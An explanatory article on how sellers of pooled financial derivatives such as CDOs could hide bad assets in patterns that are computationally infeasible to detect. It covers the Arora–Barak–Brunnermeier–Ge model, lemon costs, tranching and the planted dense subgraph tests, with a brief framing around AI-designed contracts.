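# Overseeing AI-designed contracts whose hidden properties are computationally hard to verify

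## Pooled contracts, hidden information and infeasible computations

Some financial contracts have properties that no buyer or regulator can check in a reasonable time, even when the seller has disclosed every term and every underlying asset. Research on these contracts draws on economics, where markets in which the seller knows more than the buyer have been studied since 1970, and on computer science, which studies which problems a machine can solve in practice. The best-known result is from Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), who showed in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that, under a standard hardness assumption, a seller of pooled debts can concentrate the bad ones where no feasible test will find them. The same difficulty could arise in contracts that AI systems design.

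### A pool of loans and its tranches

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on how other assets perform or on whether certain events occur. An option on a share is a derivative, and so is a contract that pays out if unemployment rises. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pools many debts and divides the pool's payments into slices, called tranches, each held by a different class of investors. A CDO's waterfall is the set of rules for who receives cash from the pool and in what order.

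*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) gives the example of a pool of 100 mortgages, each due to pay $1,000. The senior tranche receives the first $85,000, the middle tranche receives anything between $85,000 and $95,000, and the junior tranche receives the last $5,000. If eight borrowers default and the rest pay in full, the pool pays $92,000, of which senior investors get $85,000, middle investors get $7,000 and junior investors get nothing. Senior investors start to lose money only at the sixteenth default. In general, when the pool pays *x*, the tranche running from *a* to *b* receives min(*x*, *b*) − min(*x*, *a*).

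The point of dividing the pool this way becomes clearer when the default rate is uncertain. Suppose that borrowers default independently, all with the same probability, and that only the bank knows whether this probability is 10% or 15%. The expected payments, to the nearest $100, are then:

| Tranche | Expected payment at 10% defaults | Expected payment at 15% defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Senior (first $85,000) | $84,900 | $83,600 |
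| Middle ($85,000 to $95,000) | $5,000 | $1,400 |
| Junior (last $5,000) | under $100 | almost nothing |
| Whole pool | $90,000 | $85,000 |

The middle tranche loses more than 70% of its value at the higher rate, and the senior tranche loses less than 2%. An investor who buys only the senior tranche therefore has much less reason to worry about what the bank knows. All of this assumes that the defaults are independent, which Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) call "a big if" in a magazine article with the same title as their paper. Sellers justified this assumption by pooling mortgages from many different places.

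### The lemons problem, and how tranches should reduce it

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of what goes wrong when sellers know more than buyers. Its example is the used-car market, where an owner has learned whether the car is a lemon (a bad car) and a buyer cannot tell. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a market in which a sound car is worth $1,000, a lemon is worth nothing, and one used car in five is a lemon. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800. An owner who knows that the car is sound will not sell at that price, so the sound cars leave the market, and buyers who expect this will not buy at all. Sound cars sell only if their owners value them at least $200 less than buyers do, perhaps because they are moving across the country and need the cash. That $200 is the lemon cost. For a pooled product, the lemon cost is the fall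 in its expected value when lemons are present and the seller places them to the seller's own advantage.

In Akerlof's own model, no cars are sold at all. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale at a suitable price would benefit both sides. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so they won't buy at any price.

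Warranties and repair records ease the problem for cars, and in theory CDOs ease it for loans. DeMarzo (2005), in *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, considers a seller who would rather have cash than loans and who knows more about each loan than the buyers do. Pooling alone makes this seller worse off because it removes the option to choose how much of each loan to keep based on that loan's quality.

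Tranching can more than make up for the loss. In the working paper behind the article, which DeMarzo first circulated in 1997, each asset's payoff is *X* + *Z*, where *X* is what the seller already knows and *Z* is the risk that nobody can foresee. If the *Z*s are independent, they average out in a large pool. The seller can then issue a senior claim that is almost certain to pay in full, because it is sized to what the assets would pay on the worst *X* that buyers think possible. The claim's value hardly depends on the seller's private knowledge, so buyers have no reason to mark it down. If the unforeseeable risk is common to all the assets, it does not average out, and DeMarzo proves that pooling then does not benefit the seller.

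Buyers can also judge the quality of a pool of loans by what the seller keeps. In the 2011 article, a bank that knows its default rate is 15%, the worst that buyers think possible, sells the whole pool at the pessimistic price. A bank that knows its rate is 10% would lose money at that price, so it sells the first 80% of the pool's payments and keeps the risky remainder. A bank with bad loans gains little from copying this, because the remainder would be worth less to it and it wants the cash.

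That article overstates the senior tranche's chance of full payment when 15% of borrowers default. It gives 99.9%, but with 100 independent loans the chance is about 93%, and 99.9% is the figure for a 10% default rate. The economic argument still holds, because the expected shortfall is only about 0.2% of the tranche.

In DeMarzo's model, the seller issues a single CDO. Arora and colleagues found that the protection can fail for a buyer with limited computing power when a large bank issues many CDOs and decides which loans go into each.

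### Feasible and infeasible computation

Multiplying the primes 7,019 and 5,683 by hand takes a minute and gives 39,888,977. Finding the two primes from 39,888,977 takes much longer, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. Schoolbook multiplication of two 500-digit numbers needs about 250,000 single-digit multiplications, which a phone can do almost instantly. Finding the two factors of the 1,000-digit product by trying candidates one by one could take around 10^500 attempts.

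Computer scientists call a computation feasible, or polynomial-time, if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Schoolbook multiplication is feasible because doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the time. In an exponential computation, each extra digit multiplies the time by some constant, so the time soon becomes impractical for any machine. The best published factoring methods take time that grows more slowly than this but faster than any fixed power, so factoring also counts as infeasible.

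Arora and colleagues use factoring to build a contract that only its writer can price. The contract contains a 1,000-digit number. It pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of that number. Writing it takes no great skill, since the seller only has to pick two large primes and multiply them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the contract pays $1,000, counts only the two prime factors, and contains a number that ends in 7. The primes must then end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, and a buyer has no known way of telling which. Suppose also that forecasters give a 30% chance to an unemployment rate of 3% and almost none to 1%, 7% or 9%. The contract is worth $300 if the primes end in 3 and 9, and almost nothing otherwise. A buyer who thinks the two cases equally likely will offer at most $150. A seller who knows the primes end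 in 3 and 9 will refuse, so the problem in Akerlof's used-car market arises even though every word of the contract is public.

A buyer with unlimited computing power would factor the number and pay the right price, so the whole $150 gap between the good contract's value and the buyer's offer comes from the buyer's limited computing power. Arora and colleagues similarly define the cost of complexity as the extra lemon cost to buyers limited to polynomial-time computation. For this contract, an honest seller can easily fix the problem by publishing the two primes and letting anyone multiply them.

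"Infeasible" describes how the time needed to factor a number grows with its length, which doesn't determine how hard a particular number is to factor. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis factored in September with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026), Claude helped to coordinate the computing and did not find a new algorithm. By the usual formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the best published method, a 1,000-digit number would take roughly 10^18 times as much work. AI agents at Google DeepMind have also found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys for RSA, an encryption system that depends on factoring being hard. But *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048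 bits and more remain secure, and a 1,000-digit number has about 3,320 bits.

Still, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because decades of attempts have failed to find a fast method for ordinary computers (one exists for quantum computers, but nobody has built a machine large enough to run it at this scale). Such beliefs can turn out to be wrong. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published their methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the US government's guidance that the weaknesses are probably in elliptic curves, a different family of codes, and that RSA might be fine for a while. If that is right, the factoring derivative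 still works. The episode also shows that one party can know of a faster method while everyone else still treats the problem as infeasible.

### Four ways for a contract to be opaque

Buyers also misjudge contracts for more ordinary reasons, each with its own remedy. Sometimes the seller withholds facts. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the bank Goldman Sachs had worked with a short-seller, Paulson, to pick especially bad mortgages for a derivative called Abacus. Two other banks bought tranches without knowing how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, and lost almost $1 billion within months. The remedy in this case would have been to disclose the selection method.

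Uncertain models also cause trouble, because people with the same data on the loans may still disagree about what the loans are worth. DeMarzo cites an auction of mortgage-backed securities in which the winning bid averaged more than 17% above the median, even though all the bidders were sophisticated. Better data and statistics would narrow such a spread. But DeMarzo points out that banks keep their pricing models private, so some of this uncertainty comes from undisclosed information.

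People can also miss information through inattention. The economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality is that people have limited time and mental capacity, so they use rules of thumb when a full analysis would take too long. They may read only part of a long prospectus, for example. Arora and colleagues expect this to matter less in finance than elsewhere, because the stakes are high and traders face similar decisions repeatedly. More staff would help, as would software that reads every page.

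None of these remedies addresses infeasible computation. In the model that Arora and colleagues use, every transaction is public, the buyers know the correct probabilities for the assets, and they examine the products as carefully as their computers allow, but they still cannot tell a rigged portfolio from one that is not rigged. More disclosure would not help them, just as a second copy of the contract would not help the buyer of a factoring derivative. After a loss, it may be hard to tell which kind of opacity caused it. Arora and colleagues warn that the cost of complexity may be difficult to find in historical data, partly because the real market was never nearly as transparent as they assume.

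AI design raises the question because it makes searching for contract terms much easier. DeMarzo describes the set of possible security designs as infinite-dimensional, and makes the problem solvable only by adding assumptions under which the best design is ordinary debt with one number left to choose. Human structurers also narrow the options by staying close to familiar forms. An AI system can generate and price very many combinations of assets, thresholds and payment rules, and keep whichever ones earn its owner the most. Some of those may be profitable because of a property that the buyer cannot detect, even if nobody at the selling firm intended or noticed it. The factoring derivative would make any buyer suspicious, since no honest contract needs a 1,000-digit number, but a search over ordinary-looking terms might find a contract with no such warning sign. The seller may also have far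 more computing power than the pension fund or regulator that has to evaluate the contract, and so may be able to run checks that they cannot.

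## How a seller can hide bad assets in a portfolio of CDOs

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a portfolio of CDOs that all have the same size and terms. Three computer scientists (Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge) and an economist (Markus Brunnermeier) presented the result at a conference in Beijing in January 2010 and revised it in a 2012 working paper. The seller uses private knowledge only to decide which loans go into which CDO, and the buyers can see those decisions.

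### The portfolio and the trap

In the model, assets come in classes, such as loans made in one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. There are *N* classes with *C* assets in each. The seller puts each asset into exactly one of *M* products, and each product holds *D* assets, all from different classes, so *MD* = *NC*. Each asset in a good class defaults independently with probability 1/2, while every asset in a lemon class defaults. Payments are scaled so that a class pays 1 if none of its assets defaults, so a good class is worth 1/2 on average.

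Buyers know all of this. They also know that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2*n*. Only the seller knows the actual number and which classes are lemons.

The simplest product in the paper is a "binary CDO". It pays a fixed amount *V* if at most (*D* + *b*)/2 of its assets default, and nothing if more do. The number *b* sets the safety margin. *V* equals (*D* − *b*)/2*D* × *N*/*M*, which is what the surviving assets bring in when defaults just reach the threshold, so the seller can always pay. The seller keeps whatever is left over. If a product fails, the seller keeps everything its sound assets have paid, so a seller who knows where the lemons are has a reason to want failures.

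The portfolio can be drawn as a graph, with one row of dots for the products, another for the asset classes, and a line wherever a product contains an asset from a class. If the seller assigns the assets at random, the lines from the lemon classes spread across all the products. A dishonest seller instead picks *m* of the products and gives each of them *d* assets from lemon classes, many more than chance would. The graph then contains a planted dense subgraph, called a booby trap.

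Lipton's *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009) compares the seller to a card dealer who has marked the backs of the cards. In a reply to that post, Arora explained that a buyer offered only one CDO would assume the seller had put the bad assets in it, so the problem arises only with sellers who issue many CDOs.

The model applies even if no loan appears in more than one product, because loans from the same class behave alike. But Zuckerman notes that several products often do share an asset when the assets are credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults.

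### How few lemons it takes

Suppose a product has 10,000 assets (*D*) and fails if more than 5,150 of them default, so *b* is 300. Without lemons, the number of defaults averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √*D*/2, or 50. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average, so the product fails about 0.13% of the time.

Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 assets are lemons. All 600 default, and so do about half of the other 9,400, which makes 5,300 defaults on average. The threshold is now three standard deviations below that average.

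| Lemons among 10,000 assets | Average number of defaults | Chance that the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2.2% |
| 415 | 5,208 | 88% |
| 600 | 5,300 | 99.9% |

With *t* lemons, the chance of failure is roughly Φ((*t* − *b*)/√*D*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. Each extra √*D* lemons adds √*D*/2 to the average number of defaults, which is one standard deviation, so a number of lemons on the order of √*D* is enough. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election with *n* voters, where a bloc of about √*n* who vote the same way can often swing the result if everyone else votes at random.

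Pooling is meant to make a product safer because good and bad luck cancel out over many assets. The same cancellation lets a smaller share of lemons determine the outcome of a larger pool. With the same three-standard-deviation margin, the share needed is 60% for a pool of 100 assets, 6% for 10,000 and 0.6% for a million.

Suppose next that 1% of all the assets are lemons. A seller who spreads them evenly puts 100 in each product, and about 2.2% of the products fail. A seller who packs 600 into each of one-sixth of the products, and none into the rest, uses the same number of lemons but makes about 16.8% of the products fail. (Packing them in groups of about 415 would do more damage still, with about 21% failing, because the last 185 lemons in a group of 600 add little.)

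In the paper's units, the expected payments to buyers drop from 0.474*N* to 0.404*N*, a loss of 0.07*N*. The lemons reduce what the assets pay by only 0.005*N*. The buyers' loss is about fourteen times as large because of where the seller puts the lemons, and the seller keeps the difference.

This explains the seller's motive, but a trap containing a sixth of the products would be too big to hide under the paper's conditions. If *d* is around √*D*, those conditions limit the trap to at most about *n*√(*M*/*N*) products, ignoring constant factors. Suppose there are 100,000 asset classes, of which 1,000 are lemons (so *n* is 500), and 4,000 products of 10,000 assets each. The formula then allows a trap of about 100 products. If each of those holds 600 lemons and the seller spreads the remaining lemons evenly over the other 3,900 products, the overall failure rate is about 4%, compared with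 2.2% for an honest seller.

### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

The paper measures the damage by comparing expected payoffs. Let *F* be the payoff of the whole portfolio. Its lemon cost is

Δ(*F*) = E[*F* with no lemons] − min E[*F* with 2*n* lemon classes].

The minimum is over every possible choice of 2*n* classes, because the seller decides where in the graph to put the lemons. Zuckerman separates the unavoidable part of this cost, which buyers bear even when an honest seller places the lemons at random, from the part caused by dishonest placement. In the 10,000-asset example, the rise in failures from 0.13% to 2.2% is unavoidable, and the rise from 2.2% to 16.8% comes from dishonest placement.

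To define the cost of complexity, let *R* be the honest method of building portfolios, which deals the assets out at random. Let *P* be any other method whose portfolios look the same as *R*'s to a buyer limited to feasible computation. "Look the same" means that the buyer's estimates of the expected payoff differ by less than some small ε on average. Then

cost of complexity = max E[Δ(*F*) for *F* built by *P*] − E[Δ(*F*) for *F* built by *R*],

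where the maximum is over all such methods *P*. The difference is what buyers stand to lose because they cannot tell the worst of these methods from the honest one.

A buyer with unlimited computing power would not bear this cost, because they could check every group of 2*n* classes to see whether any set of products contains too many of their assets. Finding nothing would be good evidence of honesty, because a trap almost never appears by accident. Arora and colleagues prove this by counting. For a given set of *m* products and *n* classes, the chance of having *md* links between them is at most (*N* + *M*)^(−ε*md*), for some small constant ε. There are at most (*N* + *M*)^(*m*+*n*) such sets. When *md* is much larger than *n*, the chance shrinks far faster than the number of sets grows, so a random portfolio almost certainly has no trap, and a seller whose portfolio did contain one could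 not blame chance.

No real buyer can find the bad asset classes, or "lemons", by checking every possible group of them. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the example of 1,000 CDOs built from 1,000 asset classes. If ten of those classes are lemons, the buyer has about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten to check, which would take about eight million years at a billion groups a second.

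There are cleverer methods than listing every group, so the result depends on the dense subgraph assumption, which says that no feasible method works in the relevant range of sizes. Nobody has proved this assumption. According to *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), the evidence for such computational barriers is that a broad family of algorithms fails and that some of these problems have been proved at least as hard as others that researchers already believe to be hard.

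### What tranching and re-pooling change

The largest trap a seller can hide determines how much buyers can lose. For binary CDOs, the loss is roughly the number of trapped products times the payment on each. The number is about *n*√(*M*/*N*) and the payment is a little under *N*/(2*M*), so the loss is on the order of *n*√(*N*/*M*). Arora and colleagues do similar calculations for other products. The figures in brackets are for the portfolio above, with 25 asset classes for every product, 10,000 assets in each product, and 1% lemons.

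| Product | Lemon cost if buyers can rule out a trap | Lemon cost if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDO | *n* · *N*/(*M*√*D*) (0.25*n*) | *n*√(*N*/*M*) (5*n*) |
| Tranched CDO | *n* · *N*/(*MD*) (0.0025*n*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) (0.05*n*) |
| Binary CDO-squared | near 0 | *N*/4 (50*n*) |
| Tranched CDO-squared | near 0 | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) (0.05*n*) |

These formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms and assume a somewhat wider safety margin than the example does, so the bracketed figures give only a rough idea of scale. In both CDO rows, the right-hand entry is √*C* times the left-hand one, where *C* = *MD*/*N* is the number of assets in each class. With 400 assets per class, the right-hand entry is 20 times as large.

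Without derivatives, the cost is *n*. Pooling assets into binary CDOs lowers that cost for buyers who can rule out a trap and raises it for buyers who can't.

Tranching reduces the effect by making investors' losses gradual. A binary CDO pays nothing once defaults exceed 5,150, while the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO loses only one asset's payment for each default beyond that number. A product with 600 lemons has about 5,300 defaults, 150 over the threshold, so its senior investors miss 150 of the 4,850 payments due to them, or about 3%. Each default costs investors at most one payment, so the lemon cost of a tranched CDO cannot exceed *n*, wherever the seller places the lemons.

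Moving lemons between CDOs changes who bears the losses. The junior tranche of a trapped CDO can absorb only so much before the losses reach the senior tranche, while the junior tranches of the other CDOs lose less than they would have. A reader of CITP's post objected that it doesn't matter where the lemons are, because the junior tranche always takes the first losses. As another reader replied, that is true only within a single CDO.

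Suppose the seller keeps all the junior tranches in the example with one-sixth of the products trapped. If the lemons are spread evenly, a junior tranche receives about 100 asset payments on average. If they are packed into the trapped products, those products' junior tranches receive almost nothing and the others receive about 150 each, for an average of 125. Packing the lemons therefore makes the seller's tranches worth about a quarter more. The seller collects this profit by keeping the junior tranches, which buyers usually take as a sign of good faith.

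"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" studies binary CDOs even though tranched ones are more common. It argues that in practice the cost of a loss jumps as soon as a supposedly safe product loses anything, because a downgrade by the rating agencies can cause a large fall in its price, and lawsuits may follow. A tranched product that behaves this way is closer to a binary one than its payment formula suggests. This argument applies to an investor who may have to sell early or whose rules forbid holding downgraded securities, but much less to one who can wait for the payments.

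Re-pooling has the opposite effect to tranching. A CDO-squared takes the products of many CDOs as its assets, and the binary version pays *N*/4 if fewer than some number *T* of them fail, and nothing otherwise. In a large portfolio, the share of products that fail hardly varies from its expected value. If 2.2% fail without a trap and 16.8% with one, a seller can set *T* at 9.5% of the products. With 1,000 inner CDOs, an honest portfolio would have about 22 failures, give or take five, and would almost never reach 95, so the CDO-squared would be almost riskless. A trapped portfolio would have about 168 failures, which would make the CDO-squared almost worthless. A smaller trap also works if it raises the expected number of failures by more than the random variation and *T* lies between the two expected values.

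The loss from a trap is no larger for tranched CDO-squareds than for tranched CDOs. But without a trap, the lemon cost of tranched CDO-squareds falls almost to zero, so the ratio of the loss with a trap to the lemon cost without one becomes enormous.

Arora and colleagues suggest using these costs to rank financial products by complexity. Ranking products by their layers of contracts gives odd results, as Brunnermeier had pointed out in earlier work with Martin Oehmke. Shares in an investment bank that holds CDO-squareds would count as one of the most complex securities, yet people trade such shares easily every day. A ranking by cost of complexity still puts a binary CDO-squared above a CDO, and also distinguishes binary products from tranched ones with the same number of layers.

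### When buyers expect a trap

So far the buyers have paid as if the seller were honest. Real buyers who knew about booby traps would offer less, and sellers would then look for ways to reassure them. To study this, the 2012 working paper returns to DeMarzo's model, in which a seller shows that its assets are good by keeping some of them.

In the paper's example, a good class is now worth $1. The seller values a dollar's worth of assets at 90 cents because it would rather have cash. At most 20% of the classes are lemons, so the portfolio is worth between 0.8*N* and *N*. This seller has half the maximum number of lemons, so its portfolio is worth 0.9*N*. If buyers knew that, the seller could sell everything for 0.9*N*. They don't, so it has to keep a share, and it loses ten cents on every dollar's worth it keeps.

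The share the seller must keep depends on *f*, the value of what it is offering, and *f*₀, the lowest value that buyers think possible. In DeMarzo's equilibrium, the seller sells a fraction *q* = (*f*₀/*f*)^(1/(1−δ)), where δ is what a dollar of assets is worth to the seller. With δ = 0.9, the exponent is 10, so even moderate doubt among buyers greatly reduces the fraction sold. The seller's loss is then 0.1 × (0.9*N* − *qf*).

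| What the seller offers | *f*₀ | *f* | Fraction sold | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The portfolio itself, without derivatives | 0.80*N* | 0.90*N* | 31% | 6.23% of *N* |
| One tranched CDO (senior tranche) | 0.80*N* | 0.80*N* | 100% | about 1% of *N* |
| Many CDOs, buyers can rule out a trap | 0.75*N* | 0.76*N* | 88% | 2.34% of *N* |
| Many CDOs, buyers cannot | 0.60*N* | 0.80*N* | 6% | 8.54% of *N* |

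A seller who sold nothing would lose 9% of *N*, so the market in the last row has nearly closed. The seller would do better to offer the plain portfolio instead of derivatives.

Arora and colleagues assumed the values of *f*₀ and *f* in the last two rows for illustration and did not calculate them from a particular portfolio. They also place this seller at the top of the range of possible values, although it has an average number of lemons. Putting the seller in the middle of the range changes the two losses to about 1.9% and 7.5%. The order stays the same, and many CDOs with a possible trap are still worse than no derivatives.

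An honest seller gets a lower price too, because buyers can't tell its products from a dishonest seller's. The October 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* gives a simple example. Half of the sellers have no lemons, and the other half have *n* lemons and place them where they do the most harm. If a portfolio is worth *V* without lemons and the lemon cost is Δ, buyers will pay *V* − Δ/2. A seller with no lemons then gets Δ/2 less than its portfolio is worth.

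An honest seller has no practical way to show buyers that its portfolio contains no trap. A trap is easy to prove once someone has found it, since anybody can count the links, but computer scientists believe that there is no comparably short proof that a graph has no trap. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the 2011 article, concludes that either sellers fool the buyers and make excess profits, or buyers learn not to trust any seller. In the second case nobody is cheated, but sales that would have benefited both sides do not happen. The seller may not know whether its portfolio contains a trap, because real sellers choose assets under many constraints, and these could produce an unplanned dense cluster.

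One objection is that a bank selling thousands of products would not risk its reputation by cheating. *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the slides for a talk by Arora, Barak and colleagues, gives two answers. The first is that reputation can solve any lemons problem, but it lies outside their model, and they claim only that every equilibrium inside the model has the problem. The second quotes Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

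The first answer means that the cost of complexity may be small in practice if reputation works, even though the theorem is true. But reputation works only if buyers eventually find out who cheated, and the paper argues that for some default rates buyers may be unable to prove cheating even after the assets have paid or defaulted.

### Limits of the model

The assets in the model are much simpler than real loans. Loans from different classes are independent, every lemon is certain to default, and the timing of defaults doesn't matter. The seller must also put all its assets into the portfolio, so it cannot keep the good ones out. Arora and colleagues show that their results still hold if lemons are noticeably worse than good assets but not certain to default. The theorems also hold for a version of the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks commonly used to model correlated defaults.

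Shocks that hit every class at once are harder to deal with. The trap works because the number of defaults varies little by chance, by around 50 in a pool of 10,000. Packing in 600 lemons adds 300 expected defaults, six times that variation. But a recession that raised every borrower's chance of default from 50% to 53% would also add about 300, and would do so in every product. If buyers are exposed to shocks like that, the placement of the lemons may be a minor part of their risk. "Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" replies that investors can hedge against system-wide changes, for example with a price index for the industry, and that the remaining risk behaves as in its model. That is a fair answer to the extent that the index tracks the loans in the pool.

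The theorems are also asymptotic: they describe how costs grow as the portfolio becomes very large and mostly ignore constant factors. The paper describes these constants as reasonable and most of the effects as already significant "at magnitude of thousands". Its own numbers make this look optimistic. In the portfolio of 4,000 products above, the formula *n*√(*M*/*N*) gave a hidden trap of about 100 products. But the condition behind that formula depends on *d*², which is 36*D* when *d* is 6√*D*. Keeping the factor of 36 reduces the trap to about three products. The buyers' loss would then be less than a tenth of what the lemons cost on their own.

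The sizes suggested for CDO-squareds raise a similar doubt. The paper sets *D* = *N*^0.3 and again uses *d* = 6√*D*. With a million asset classes, each product would hold 63 assets, and 48 of them would have to be lemons in a trapped product.

Neither calculation shows that larger traps are easy to find. The condition describes growth rates, so it doesn't set a cut-off for any actual portfolio. The theorems also don't establish how large a trap could stay hidden in a portfolio of realistic size. In his reply to Lipton, Arora agreed that there are probably ways around the difficulty for moderate sizes.

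The market example also needs the symmetry assumption: all *M* CDOs have the same structure, and the seller keeps the same fraction of each. Without it, a seller might be able to signal quality by treating some products differently from others. The authors tried two such strategies. In the first, the seller puts all the lemons into a separate portfolio and gives it away. This doesn't raise the price of the remaining portfolio, because the price depends on the worst case buyers fear there, which stays the same. In the second, the seller splits the assets into two equal portfolios and keeps a different fraction of each, but the calculation shows that equal fractions are best. The authors conjecture that no strategy of this kind works, but they have not proved it.

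Nobody has measured the cost of complexity in a real market either. In the comments on CITP's post, Barak agreed that the paper does not thoroughly study the derivatives that people actually trade. He argued that if a problem is infeasible in a simple model, real-world complications should only make it harder. His argument holds for pricing in general, because a method that could price every realistic portfolio would also have to price the simple ones. But it does not show whether any of the portfolios that banks sold were hard cases.

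To find out, a researcher would need a list of all the products a bank had sold and the assets in each. According to the paper, no such public record exists. Even with the list, finding a well-hidden trap would require the same infeasible search that buyers face.

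## How hard the hidden pattern is to find

A buyer who suspects a trap has to decide whether the seller assigned assets to products at random. Computer scientists call this the planted dense subgraph problem. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* models it with a coin toss. On heads, the builder assigns the assets at random. On tails, the builder plants a trap of *m* products, each with *d* extra assets from a set of 2*n* lemon classes, and adjusts the other products so that lemon classes appear about as often as any other class. The buyer sees only the finished portfolio and has to guess the toss.

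Under the dense subgraph assumption, no feasible algorithm guesses noticeably better than chance in a stated range of sizes. Arora and colleagues found that range by working out where the known tests fail.

### The known tests

The most obvious test compares products two at a time. Two products in an honest portfolio share about *D*²/*N* classes, give or take *D*/√*N*. Two trapped products share about *d*²/*n* more, because they draw heavily on the same lemon set. If this excess is larger than about √(*D*² log *N*/*N*), the buyer can find the trap by sorting pairs by how many classes they share, since the top pairs will all be trapped products. A seller who uses about √*D* lemons per trapped product avoids detection by this test as long as the lemon set is larger than about √*N*.

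An excess too small to see in any one pair may still show up in the total. A four-cycle is a pair of products that share a pair of classes. An honest portfolio has about *M*²*D*⁴/(4*N*²) of them, and this number varies by roughly its own square root, *MD*²/(2*N*). A trap adds about *m*²*d*⁴/(4*n*²). Ignoring a factor of two, the test therefore fails when (*md*²/*n*)² is much smaller than *MD*²/*N*. (The paper's appendix analyses a looser model in which the number of links is itself random, and the extra noise makes the test weaker there.)

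Semidefinite programming can compute upper limits on quantities that are infeasible to compute exactly. Here it gives an upper limit on the number of links between any *m* products and any *n* classes. For a random portfolio, the limit is around √(*Dmn*). A trap has *md* links, so if *md* is larger than √(*Dmn*), the limit for a trapped portfolio is noticeably higher than for a random one. When *d* is close to √*D*, this requires more trapped products than lemon classes.

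The most powerful of these tests came from Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting High Log-Densities*. A graph with *v* nodes has log-density α if each node has *v*^α links on average, so a million nodes with 1,000 links each have a log-density of 0.5. A feasible algorithm can detect a hidden group whose log-density is higher than that of the whole graph by counting small tree-shaped patterns, though it takes longer as the gap narrows. For a threshold of 2/3, it takes three nodes at a time and counts the neighbours all three share. In a random graph below the threshold, this count never gets much above log *v*, while a group above the threshold contains three nodes that share far more neighbours.

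Groups just below the threshold can still be far denser than random ones. In the million-node graph, 1,000 randomly chosen nodes have about one link each to others in the group. Bhaskara and colleagues could not feasibly detect a planted group of that size with slightly under 32 such links per node, and posed detecting one as an open problem.

Their algorithm does not apply directly to graphs with products on one side and classes on the other, but Arora and colleagues assumed "for safety" that a similar algorithm would. They therefore required log *d*/log *m* to be less than log *D*/log *M*. If *d* is √*D*, *m* must be larger than √*M*. The same argument for classes requires *n* to be larger than √*N*.

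The assumption combines these limits. It applies when (*md*²/*n*)² grows more slowly than *MD*²/*N*, *m* and *n* grow faster than √*M* and √*N* by some fixed power, *d* is about √*D* ignoring logarithmic factors, and *N* grows more slowly than *MD*. A trap must therefore have enough products to avoid detection by the log-density test, but few enough to avoid detection by the four-cycle count. Arora and colleagues wrote that this assumption was almost the strongest consistent with what was then known, and that better algorithms would reduce the costs they had calculated.

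### A portfolio with a million asset classes

Suppose a bank sells 10,000 products, each containing 10,000 assets. The assets come from a million classes, 10,000 of which are lemons. Each class then has 100 assets, and an honest product contains about 100 lemons. A dishonest seller puts 600 lemons into each trapped product.

*MD*²/*N* is then a million, so *md*²/*n* has to be far below 1,000. Since *d*² is 360,000, *m*, the number of trapped products, has to be far below *n*/360. The paper uses *n* for half the lemon set when it states the assumption and for the whole set when it analyses four-cycles, so this limit is about 14 or 28. But *m* also has to be larger than √*M*, which is 100. No number satisfies both conditions, so the assumption doesn't cover any trap in this portfolio. If the log-density condition is applied with the actual 600 lemons instead of √*D*, the minimum for *m* rises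 to 600.

Selling more products would not help, because *M* cancels out of the comparison between the two limits. With 600 lemons per trapped product, the limits meet only when *n* reaches 36√*N*. If 1% of asset classes are lemons, that requires at least 13 million classes, or 52 million if *n* is half the lemon set. Even 13 million separate classes seems implausible for a bank's loans.

In this portfolio, two honest products share about 100 classes, with a standard deviation of 10, and two trapped ones share about 125. This difference is too small to identify a trapped pair, because more than 300,000 of the 50 million honest pairs share at least that many. The total number of four-cycles is more informative. An honest portfolio has about 245 billion, with a standard deviation of about half a million.

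| Trapped products | Extra four-cycles | Excess in standard deviations | Correct guesses using this count | Products expected to fail (228 if honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30,000 | 0.06 | 51% | 237 |
| 28 | 125,000 | 0.25 | 55% | 247 |
| 50 | 400,000 | 0.8 | 66% | 263 |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 3.3 | 95% | 300 |
| 200 | 6.6 million | 13 | almost 100% | 374 |

The count takes around five billion simple steps, or a few minutes on a laptop. So in this model, a trap large enough to cost buyers a lot is also large enough to detect with a quick test.

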